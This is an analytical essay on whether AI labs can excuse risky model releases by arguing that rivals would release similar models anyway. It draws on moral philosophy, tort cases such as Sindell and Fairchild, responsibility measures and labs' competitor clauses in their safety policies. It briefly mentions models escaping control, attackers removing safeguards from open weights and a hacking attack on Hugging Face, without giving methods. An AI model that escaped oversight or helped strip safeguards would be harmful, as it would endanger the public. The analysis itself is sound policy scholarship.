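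The last case depends heavily on certainty about what the other man will do. Parfit points out that if there is any chance that the other man will hold back, each should hold back too, because doing so cannot make things worse and might save a life.

An AI lab that holds back a model gives up the benefits of releasing it, so it matters how likely a rival is to hold back too. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and lab A is 99% sure that lab B will release. If A holds back, the yearly risk falls by 9 percentage points, but only if B also holds back. The expected reduction is therefore 1% of 9 points, or 0.09 points, which is worth $900 million a year. To justify releasing, A would need to expect at least that much in benefits. If A were 99.99% sure about B, the figure would fall to $9 million. A developer that calls a rival's release inevitable should therefore say how sure it is,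 since "almost certain" could mean 99% or 99.99%.

Petersson (2004) suggests a different repair in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*. He argues that each killer's act is wrong because of its causal connection to the death, which can exist even if the man would have died anyway. Belonging to a group is not enough by itself. This view resembles the NESS test and avoids the puzzle about who is in the group. It explains why the killers' acts are wrong while a bystander's is not. But it does not answer lab A's complaint either, because A still could not have prevented anything by acting differently.

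### Small chances of tipping a threshold

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) argues that consequentialists don't need to appeal to groups, because most acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. Its main example is buying a chicken. A butcher might order a crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales, rather than one chicken after each sale. Each customer then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that causes 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken individually.

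Parfit makes a similar point about nuclear reactors. If every component has a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, an engineer who ignores such small chances will fairly soon be responsible for one, because reactors have many components. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles tiny effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's framework does.

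Appealing to expected harm is a good answer to most real claims that a release makes no difference, since a developer is rarely certain that a rival will release or that attackers would switch to a substitute. But Kagan's result that expected harm equals average harm depends on a recurring threshold, as when the butcher reorders after every 25 sales. The two-lab case doesn't fit because the risk jumps only once, with the first release.

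Suppose there are 19 other labs and each has an independent 20% chance of releasing an equally dangerous model. Lab A's release adds to the risk only if all 19 hold back, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%. Since a release by at least one lab adds 9 percentage points to the yearly risk, A's expected contribution is 0.13 points. If A releases, 4.8 labs will do so on average, and an equal share of the 9 points would be about 1.9. A's expected contribution is well above zero but far below that share.

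Kagan accepts that his argument would not apply to a customer who knew that exactly 66 other chickens would be sold that day. Buying the 67th would change nothing, so a consequentialist could not object to it because of the chickens. A developer with proof of a perfect substitute would be in the same position. If an open-weight rival is already public, the developer doesn't have to guess whether it will be released, but would still have to guess how many attackers would use the rival.

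The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that the chance of making a difference may be much smaller than Kagan assumes. Shops throw away unsold meat, and wholesalers and farms can absorb small changes in demand. One purchase might therefore have far less than a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens. A developer could make a similar argument if a dozen equally good models were already available, because removing one would hardly affect attackers. But the developer would have to show that the models were equally good for the attack in question.

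Kagan also argued that every harm of this kind must have a threshold somewhere. If the electric current applied to a torture victim rises in a thousand tiny steps from painless to agonising, at least one step must feel different from the last. Julia Nefsky objected that the boundary between more and less pain may be vague, so no single step has to make the difference. Her objection matters more for harms that build up gradually, such as a slow loss of trust in what people read online, than for a catastrophe, which either happens or does not.

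### What "someone else would" can mean

"Someone else would do it anyway" covers situations in which holding back would have very different results. In the hypothetical cases below, lab A's model would lead to 10 successful attacks a year. Lab B has either an equally dangerous model, which would add no attacks if A's were already out, or a more dangerous one, which would lead to 15.

| What lab B does | Attacks if A releases | Attacks if A holds back | Prevented by holding back |
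|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly releases an equal model | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Has an 80% chance of releasing an equal model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Releases a more dangerous model only if A holds back | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Releases a more dangerous model only if A releases | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A developer who says "someone else would do it" usually means the case in the top row. Often the developer can show at most the 80% chance, in which case holding back would prevent two attacks a year.

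The bottom two rows have the same labs and models and differ only in how B reacts to A, which determines whether A's release prevents five attacks or causes fifteen. B's reaction depends on its plans, which benchmarks don't measure. If B's managers want to fill a gap in the market, A may do some good by filling it first, but if they are worried about falling behind, A's release may prompt them to release their own model.

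Two labs may also both release because each expects the other to, when both might have held back if either had credibly promised to. This differs from a case where a rival would have released whatever anyone else did, though the two may look the same from outside. Parfit's point about the killers' agreement applies here too. A lab that announces in advance that it will match any rival's release makes the rival's release more likely, so it cannot then treat that release as something that would have happened regardless.

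### The argument from a worse supplier

On a more ambitious version of the slogan, a careful supplier should act because a worse one otherwise would. George's replacement would have made more weapons than he would. MacAskill gives the real example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Hardly anyone thinks he should have refused the work to avoid complicity.

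A careful AI company could argue that if it left the market, its users would go to a company with weaker safeguards. This can be a good argument, but it needs more evidence than Schindler's did.

Only one person could have Schindler's job or George's, so taking it kept somebody worse out. A model release doesn't keep worse models out, because people can still download GLM-5.3 after a careful company launches its own model. The company must therefore show that its model draws people away from the worse one, and it matters a great deal which people it draws away.

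Suppose a careless lab's model has a million ordinary users and 100 attackers. Each year, the ordinary users have 10 serious accidents and 10 of the attackers succeed. A careful lab then launches a model with half the accident rate and with safeguards that cut an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 2%. If 60% of ordinary users switch, accidents fall from 10 to 7. But attackers have good reason to stay with the careless lab. If only five of them switch, successful attacks fall from 10 to 9.6. And if the careless lab responds to the competition by loosening its filters, so that 11% of its remaining attackers succeed, successful attacks rise to about 10.6, more than before the careful lab's launch.

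The argument is much stronger for accidents than for misuse, where even a small reaction from the rival can reverse the result. A company that relies on this argument should have data on where its users came from and some evidence of how competitors responded to its earlier releases.

The careful supplier also has to stay careful. MacAskill worries that an altruist in a lucrative job may burn out or adopt her colleagues' values, and he suggests that she announce her plans publicly or even bind herself legally to donate. A company under commercial pressure faces a similar danger. Its claim that it will stay careful would be more believable if it had accepted commitments that it could not quietly drop and had kept its safeguards through earlier rounds of competition.

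A lab may also be tempted to assume that its rival is the careless one. Two labs could each believe this about the other and release their models to keep the other from dominating the market. They cannot both be the safer lab, and an outside comparison of their safeguards could show which of them, if either, has grounds for its belief.

Even if this argument succeeds, it justifies only a careful release. If a company publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and the company will then have supplied the careless model itself.

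## Dividing responsibility among several suppliers

Courts sometimes know that one company's product caused a harm but not which company's. Better records would solve such an unknown-source case by identifying the supplier and clearing the rest. Records do not help when a harm is overdetermined, meaning that several suppliers each did enough to cause it or stood ready to, because everyone may already know exactly what happened. The no-difference defence concerns overdetermination, because a lab that says an attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the attacker used its own.

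The best-known rules for dividing liability among suppliers come from cases where the source of the harmful product was unknown. These rules fit AI less well than they seem to, but the cases show how courts treated companies whose products really were interchangeable.

### One shot from two guns

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters carelessly fired towards a third at about the same time and from about the same distance, and pellets from one of the guns hit him in the eye. The two were equally likely to have fired that shot, so the injured man could not show that either had probably done it, and under the ordinary burden of proof neither would have been liable.

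The Supreme Court of California instead told each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so the court held both liable for all of the harm. It reasoned that both had been careless, and that if one could escape for lack of proof, so could the other, leaving the innocent victim with nothing. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

The rule depends on every defendant being at fault. In a 1978 case, also from California, a man injured by a defective sabre sued two manufacturers. He claimed that only one of them had made a defective sabre, but he could not say which because the sabre had got mixed up with others after the accident. He lost against both. The same could happen to a hospital if one lab released its model carelessly, another took every reasonable precaution, and nobody could tell which model the attacker had used.

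### A pill from any of 200 companies

Market-share liability began with the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). For decades, American companies had sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer at least 10 or 12 years after exposure in the womb. Judith Sindell, one of those daughters, sued eleven of the roughly 200 companies that had made the drug. They all used the same formula, and according to her complaint, pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. By the time she fell ill, she could not find out which company had made her mother's pills.

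The rule from *Summers* did not fit Sindell's case. Both possible shooters in *Summers* had been in court, but only five drug companies were involved in Sindell's appeal, and the one that made her mother's pills might not have been among them.

The court adapted the rule by four votes to three. A plaintiff no longer had to identify the company that made the pills her mother took, provided she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each defendant would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. The majority thought that negligent companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent plaintiff, that the companies could insure against it, and that liability would give them a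 reason to make safer drugs.

Suppose DES injured 100 women, each with losses of $1 million, and one company sold 20% of the pills. If records showed whose pills caused each injury, that company would lose about 20 cases and pay $1 million in each. Under market-share liability, it would pay $200,000 in each of the 100 cases. Either way, it would pay about $20 million, which is roughly the harm its own pills did.

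Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay a woman even though it very probably had nothing to do with her illness. That is true of this company in all 100 cases, since in each there is an 80% chance that another company made the pills. The majority's answer works only over many cases, and only if most courts follow the same rule. Richardson expected that most would not, and that companies that could be sued in California would pay too much.

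The court later held that 10% of the market was not a substantial share, and that each company owed only its market share of the damages. Geistfeld (2006), in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, explains the second ruling with an example of six defendants that each have 10% of the market. If they had to cover the whole loss together, each would pay 16.7%, which is more than its market share. Limiting each company to 10% avoids that overcharge, but the plaintiff then recovers only 60% of her loss.

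The New York Court of Appeals went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1989), which set the rules for nearly 500 similar lawsuits in the state. The court divided liability by share of the national market, and a company could not avoid liability even by proving that the plaintiff's mother had never taken its pills. Page (2019), in *Write This Down*, explains that the court measured each company's culpability by the risk it had created for the public. On that view, a company that happened not to supply a particular pharmacy would get a "windfall" if it escaped liability. Geistfeld thinks this rule breaks with *Summers*, where each defendant might have fired the shot.

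### The next bottle on the shelf

DES makers had a much better factual basis than AI developers do for arguing that their own sales made no difference. The pills were chemically identical, and if one company had stopped selling them, the pharmacist would probably have dispensed another company's.

The *Sindell* opinion never discusses this argument. The companies argued instead that nobody could prove whose pills the mother had taken. But the court showed what it assumed when it discussed a second plaintiff, Maureen Rogers, who claimed to know that Eli Lilly had made her mother's pills. The court said that much of its discussion would apply to Rogers only if she failed to prove this. If she succeeded, she would have an ordinary case against Lilly, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Lilly could have answered that a rival's pills would have done the same damage.

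Market-share liability also gives no discount for substitutes when setting damages. In the example of 100 women, one company's pills injured 20. Withdrawing those pills might have saved hardly any of the 20, so the company's marginal contribution may have been close to zero, but the court would still charge it for all 20. The damages are based on an estimate of how much harm came from each company's product, not on how much harm withdrawing it would have prevented.

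In a 1992 asbestos case that Geistfeld quotes, a Maryland court held that no supplier has a defence "solely on the ground" that the victim would probably have got the same disease from other suppliers' fibres. Geistfeld finds a general principle behind such rulings. It applies when the plaintiff has proved that each defendant may have wrongfully caused the harm, that at least one of them did, and that any who did would be liable. No defendant can then escape liability by pointing to the others' wrongdoing if the same argument would free them all. Otherwise, accepting the argument from each defendant would mean concluding that none of them harmed the plaintiff, when the plaintiff has proved that at least one did.

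Under this principle, two careless labs could not each defend its release by pointing to the other's model. A lab could still point to a source that involved no wrongdoing, such as a public library.

### Asbestos and insolvent employers

British courts faced the unknown-source problem in cases about mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes decades after exposure. In the House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos dust while working for more than one careless employer. Doctors could not tell which employer's dust had started the disease. In the earlier example of the five mines, by contrast, any two exposures were known to be enough. Under the usual test, each employer could blame another and every claim would fail. The judges unanimously allowed the claims and let a worker recover full damages from any one of the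 employers.

Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords held by four votes to one that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to how much it had added to the risk. According to the Law Gazette's *Damages in an indivisible injury case*, Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the courts had made an exception to help victims by holding employers liable for harm they only "may" have caused, so fairness required dividing the damages among them.

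The drawback was that many former employers no longer existed. In some of the claims before the court, the companies responsible for most of the exposure were insolvent, according to a Global Health Rights summary. Suppose a widow's claim is worth £200,000, and three employers created 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk. If the first is bankrupt, she receives only £100,000 under *Barker*. Under the earlier rule, she could collect the full £200,000 from either of the others, and those two could then split it £120,000 to £80,000.

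Parliament restored full liability within months, through section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, but only for mesothelioma. The reasoning in *Barker* can still apply to other diseases that fall within the *Fairchild* exception. Lawyers discussing *Barker* in the ODG archive in 2006 thought the judges leaned towards applying the exception only where every serious possible cause worked through a single agent, such as asbestos dust.

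### Whether AI models qualify

According to Page, market-share liability applies only if several manufacturers made an identical product and the plaintiff cannot tell whose unit caused the harm. American courts have mostly been strict about both conditions. They refused to apply the rule to lead paint, because manufacturers used different amounts of lead, and to breast implants, because designs and warnings varied. Smokers could not use it because they knew which brands they had smoked. Page found one exception, in Hawaii, where a man who caught HIV from a blood product could sue on this basis even though the product varied with the donor.

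Many states reject the rule even for DES. By 2005, no more than twenty jurisdictions had decided whether to adopt it, and nine had refused, including courts in Missouri, Iowa and Illinois. Alabama's legislature has abolished market-share claims that would make a company pay for a product it did not manufacture, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog's *Innovator Liability at 100* (2014).

AI models from different developers would probably fail the first condition, because they are less alike than two brands of lead paint. Their hacking abilities and refusal rates differ widely.

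The closest match to DES is a single open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, that several companies host. Every copy is identical, so a victim might be unable to tell which host an attacker had used. But a court would not need market shares to identify the developer, since all the copies came from Z.ai.

The second condition depends on records. A developer that hosts its own model can search its logs, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators may also find downloaded weights on a suspect's computer. If they know which model the attacker used, the ordinary rules of causation apply. A court is most likely to face an unknown source when someone follows a model's advice, perhaps on making a poison, and then wipes the computer.

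California's rule would favour developers that keep good logs, because they could prove that the request never reached them. Developers of open-weight models have no such logs, so they would remain liable for a share of the damages. Under New York's rule, developers could not use logs to escape liability, so they would have less reason to keep them.

Even if courts relaxed both conditions, a model's share of usage would be a poor measure of its danger. In Geistfeld's example, one of two bus companies owns 51% of the buses in town, but if it trains its drivers much better, the chance that its bus hit a given pedestrian is below 51%. Suppose model A handles 90% of all requests and one in a million leads to a successful attack, while model B handles 10% and the rate is 20 in a million. Model B then accounts for 69% of successful attacks (2 of every 2.9), but its developer would pay for only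 10% if liability followed market share. DES makers did not have this problem because their pills were equally dangerous. A court could divide liability by share of harmful use instead, but nobody has counted the attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

### Proposals for AI

Some legal scholars are more optimistic. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harms will appear only years later. Lior adds that the rule would encourage companies to track what they distribute.

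The point about delay is the strongest of these. If a harm takes ten years to appear, the logs may be gone, and the problem starts to resemble the one in the DES cases. The claim about similarity is weaker, because courts have asked for identical products, and models trained by similar methods can behave very differently. The industry has also spread out since 2024, and the best open-weight models now come from several Chinese developers that an American court may struggle to reach.

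*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) starts from a different problem, which is that some AI injuries can be shown only statistically, across a group. In the earlier example of partial substitutes, for instance, five attacks succeeded with model A, but only 1.3 successes were additional, and no single hospital could prove that it would have escaped without the release. A joint lawsuit could at least establish the total. The court would still have to decide whether the developer should pay for 1.3 attacks or five, and the DES cases support five.

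Other proposals divide liability among the companies that provide the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would set each party's share by how far its intentions shaped the harmful output. If a user removes the safeguards from a model accessed through an API, liability would shift from the developer towards the deployer and the user. The case for shifting it is weaker with open weights, because a developer that publishes them knows somebody will probably remove the safeguards.

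The same paper suggests pooled funds as a complement, citing the US vaccine injury fund. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements, in which the government does not decide whether the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund would spare victims from arguing over whose model caused the harm. But if every developer paid the same levy, a careless one would pay no more than a careful one.

Nearly all of these rules assume that somebody has already established fault. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some qualifications, as the main basis for liability in the development and release of foundation models. Under that approach, a developer that took reasonable care would not owe any share of the damages, however many people used its model.

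### Degree of responsibility

Courts divide damages by each defendant's sales or contribution to the risk. Neither measure helps much when everyone knows who did what and no single act was necessary for the harm. Computer scientists and economists have proposed formulas that cover such cases.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), start from the idea that an act can be more or less close to being decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on the act. Then:

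Degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

The degree of responsibility is 1 for an act that was necessary as things stood (*k* = 0) and 0 for an act that was not a cause at all. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6.

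In the example of the two labs, let the harm be the rise in yearly risk from 1% to 10%. Lab A's release was not decisive, but it would have been if lab B had held back. Because only one change is needed to make A's release decisive, A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is B's. In the poisoning example, any two of the three doses are enough, so removing one makes both remaining doses decisive. Each poisoner therefore also has a degree of 1/2.

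The formula handles pre-emption well. Suppose the attacker used model A and never ran B. Chockler and Halpern count only changes to what actually happened, so an analyst can hold B's non-use fixed without adding to the count. The attack then depends entirely on A, so A's release has a degree of responsibility of 1 and B's has 0. As with the NESS test, the analysis must separate the use of A from the use of B to get this result.

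These degrees should not be used as shares of damages, because they can add up to more than 1. The three poisoners' degrees add up to 1.5, and the six decisive voters' degrees add up to 6. This is not a problem if the degrees measure blame, since six people can each be fully to blame for the same thing. But if the poisoners' degrees set their shares of damages, a victim who lost $1 million would collect $1.5 million.

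### The Shapley value

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure of each actor's share that always adds up to the total. If the actors join one at a time, each adds some amount to the total on arrival. An actor's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

With two labs there are two possible orders, and in each the first lab adds 9 percentage points of risk and the second adds nothing. Each lab comes first in one of the two orders, so its average is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 points, and together the labs account for all 9. With three poisoners there are six orders, and the second dose always causes the harm. Each person comes second in two of the six, so each has a share of 1/3.

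The measure also accounts for imperfect substitution. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the first release adds 1 percentage point to the chance that at least one escapes, and the second adds 0.99. Each lab's share is 0.995 points, almost all of its own model's risk, because neither release replaces the other.

Shapley values are harder to defend as a way to divide compensation for a particular attack. Suppose 100 attackers would succeed 5% of the time with model A, 4% with B and 1% with neither. A alone would add 4 successes and B alone would add 3. With both available, every attacker uses A, so the two models together add 4. A's Shapley value is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and B's is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. B's developer would therefore be held responsible for 1.5 attacks even though no attacker used its model. Shapley values might be a reasonable basis for a yearly levy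 on dangerous releases, much as New York charged drug companies for the risk they had created, but a court deciding who damaged a particular hospital should not use them.

The result also depends on whom the analyst counts. Suppose an attack needs an attacker and at least one of the two models. If the analyst includes the attacker, the three parties can be added in six orders. Lab A makes the attack possible only when the attacker comes first and A second, so its Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Lab B's is also 1/6, and the attacker's is 2/3. The labs' degrees of responsibility stay at 1/2 each, and the attacker's is 1. Adding the hospital that failed to repair its software would reduce the labs' Shapley values further. A developer could therefore reduce its Shapley value just by naming more participants.

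The Shapley value averages over hypothetical release orders, so it also ignores the actual order. If B published its weights a year before A, A can argue that its own release added nothing, yet the Shapley value still assigns it 4.5 points. This seems fair if A would have released its model regardless, but harsh if A waited until holding back was pointless. The same difference mattered under Parfit's principle about sets of acts.

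### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the two labs and the three poisoners.

| Rule | Each of two labs | Each of three poisoners | Do the shares add up to the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | No, they add up to nothing |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | For the labs, but not for the poisoners |
| Shapley value | 4.5 points | 1/3 | Always |
| Market share | By sales or use, if the source of a harm is unknown | Not applicable, since all three doses are known | Only if every supplier is in court |
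| Joint and several liability | Up to the whole loss | Up to the whole loss | The victim collects the loss only once |

The but-for test is the only one of these rules under which the labs' no-difference defence succeeds, but it also clears all three poisoners.

### Smaller shares as wrongdoers multiply

Dividing responsibility is a problem because each lab's share shrinks as more labs join in. If *n* labs release equally dangerous models and any one model is enough to raise the risk by the full 9 points, each lab's Shapley value is 9/*n* points and its degree of responsibility is 1/*n*. With 20 labs, these are 0.45 points and 1/20. Each lab can therefore say that its share is small, though not zero, and can shrink it further by persuading others to copy its release.

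How responsibility is divided affects labs' incentives to release. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 9-percentage-point increase in its yearly probability adds $90 billion a year in expected losses. A single lab that had to pay that amount would not release a model that earned it $20 billion. If ten labs split the amount equally, each would pay $9 billion and would profit from releasing such a model.

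The ten labs' combined revenue of $200 billion justifies their $90 billion of harm only if that revenue reflects new benefits to the public. If the labs mostly take customers from each other, the tenth release adds little for anyone except its developer, and the public may be bearing $90 billion of risk for benefits that one or two models would have provided.

The law deals with shrinking shares of responsibility mainly through joint and several liability, which makes each wrongdoer liable to the victim for the full loss. The victim can collect it from any of them, though only once, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the rest. If a hospital lost $10 million in an attack using two models carelessly released by labs A and B, it could recover all of it from A, even if B was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. A could not reduce the hospital's compensation by pointing out how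 many others were involved.

Lior would apply this rule to everyone who jointly controls an AI agent that does damage. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes joint liability for the developers and deployers of continuously deployed systems. Under this proposal, developers could not use contracts to pass their obligation on to deployers or users, and could escape liability only if they had disclosed enough about what went into the system.

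The rule can be unfair to a minor participant. A rich lab whose model did a small part of the work might have to pay all the damages because the other developer was abroad, and victims would learn to sue the richest lab first. *Barker* was meant to prevent this unfairness. But somebody has to bear the missing share, and Parliament decided that careless employers, rather than people dying of mesothelioma, should bear it. The same choice seems right for two careless labs and a hospital, but much less clearly so for a lab whose model only corrected the attacker's spelling.

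Insurance may limit how broadly the rule can apply. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for a whole enterprise could raise insurance costs so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect. A lab that might have to pay for harm caused by its rivals' models would be especially hard to insure, because the insurer would have to assess the risk of releases its client does not control.

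Joint and several liability also does little to strengthen labs' incentive to be careful when every wrongdoer can pay, because each of the ten labs still pays $9 billion once they have settled contributions among themselves. A regulator could address this by fining each lab for its own careless release, whatever the others did. Damages have to match the victim's loss, so each lab pays less when more labs share them, but a fine can be the same for the tenth lab as for the first.

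## Clauses about competitors in AI companies' safety policies

Courts mostly deal with a release after it has done harm. If a rival has just launched a dangerous model with weak safeguards, what a lab must do before its own release depends largely on a policy the lab wrote for itself. Several labs' policies contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards depend on what other developers do. Such a clause turns the no-difference defence, the argument that a release adds little risk when substitutes exist, into a standing rule before anyone knows which release it will be used to excuse.

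### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous models into two levels. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

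The competitor clause covers both levels. If another leading developer releases or develops such a model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area, but only if:

1. it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it publicly acknowledges the change;
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

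Adding no risk is much harder than staying safer than a careless rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attackers and the rival's stop 5%. Attackers succeed 10% of the time with either model, and 1% of the time when safeguards force them back to ordinary tools. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 50%, it is still far more protective than the rival. But if 40 of every 100 attackers would never have used the rival's model, the chance of success for those 40 rises from 1.9% to 5.5%, which adds about 1.4 successful attacks per 100 attackers. The framework sets no figure for a "meaningful" increase, so OpenAI would have to decide whether this increase is meaningful.

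Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a rival's release can change the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model but not how it classifies the model, because it measures danger against a fixed baseline. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that people could not achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. The framework suggests the tools of 2021 as the comparison.

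Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to this routine judgement. On a literal reading, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model was already available, and call them sufficient rather than adjusted. But it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so an attentive reader might notice if this happened.

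The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the decision and can make it without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI may soon drop its competitor clause of April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the existing framework, under which it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wants before training continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is organised around containing,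 testing and monitoring its own models. If the competitor clause is dropped, the biggest loss would be the requirement to stay safer than the rival.

### How Anthropic's exception became the rule

Anthropic started from a stricter position. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". The 2023 text allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, in which a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

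The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor. Anthropic's stated reason was that it would add little to the risk, a slightly weaker form of the no-difference defence. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it.

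Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general promise, so an exception to it was no longer necessary. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to doing alone.

### Disclosure and approval in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this structure and sets rules for how the company may argue from its rivals' behaviour. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is important because, in the two-lab case, each lab can call the other's release unavoidable even though together they could avoid both.

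Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk analysis even though the industry-wide risk is high, the report must compare the company's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain what role the comparison played. It must also describe any benefits of keeping the company's models available or advancing the frontier, and what the company did to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

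The requirement to report on advocacy is the most unusual. A company that justifies a release by pointing to the risk others create has to show that it has tried to reduce that risk, which makes it harder to do nothing and call the risk unavoidable.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve it only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role. OpenAI's framework requires no extra approval. But OpenAI's clause limits what the company may do, whereas these Anthropic provisions mainly limit how the company decides and what it publishes, so Anthropic could make all these disclosures, get the required approvals and still have weaker safeguards than the rival it cited.

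### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.4 limits what Anthropic may do in some situations. Two of its three commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

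| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
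| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise about being in the lead is a fair test of whether a company means what it says about competitors. A lab that justifies a release by saying that others can do the same can't use that argument when no one else can, and Anthropic accepts this. But the promise covers only automated research, so a lead in hacking alone, such as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview in April 2026, would not trigger it.

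No promise to delay covers the case the no-difference defence is about, where at least one capable rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors applies only if every competitor is safe, so it becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them meet it is 41% with four competitors (0.8⁴) and 13% with nine.

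Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting, said the company had activated part of the policy. If that part is the threshold for automated research, the promises about highly capable models may already apply.

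### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 takes a looser approach, treating some protections as recommendations for the whole industry because they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It also warns that Google's own adoption may depend on whether other companies do the same. This reasoning is sound for security against theft, since a thief who can take equally dangerous weights from a careless lab gains little by stealing Google's too. It is weaker for safeguards against a model's own unauthorised actions, because protecting one model does some good even if another is unprotected.

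Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, includes the comparison in its danger threshold. A model reaches the most serious level, at which Meta would stop development, if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat scenario. Much like the but-for test, this depends on whether the scenario would be impossible without the model, and it can fail in the same way. If two companies each build a model that would let a small group make a particular weapon, neither model uniquely enables this, so on a literal reading neither reaches the threshold.

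Whether the test has this result depends on what counts as an existing alternative. OpenAI's "net new" requirement, which drew partly on Meta's framework, excludes frontier AI from the comparison. Under that definition, both models would count as dangerous, because nobody could make the weapon with only textbooks and ordinary software. The same wording can therefore set either a fixed standard or one that each new release weakens, so a company using it should state which it means.

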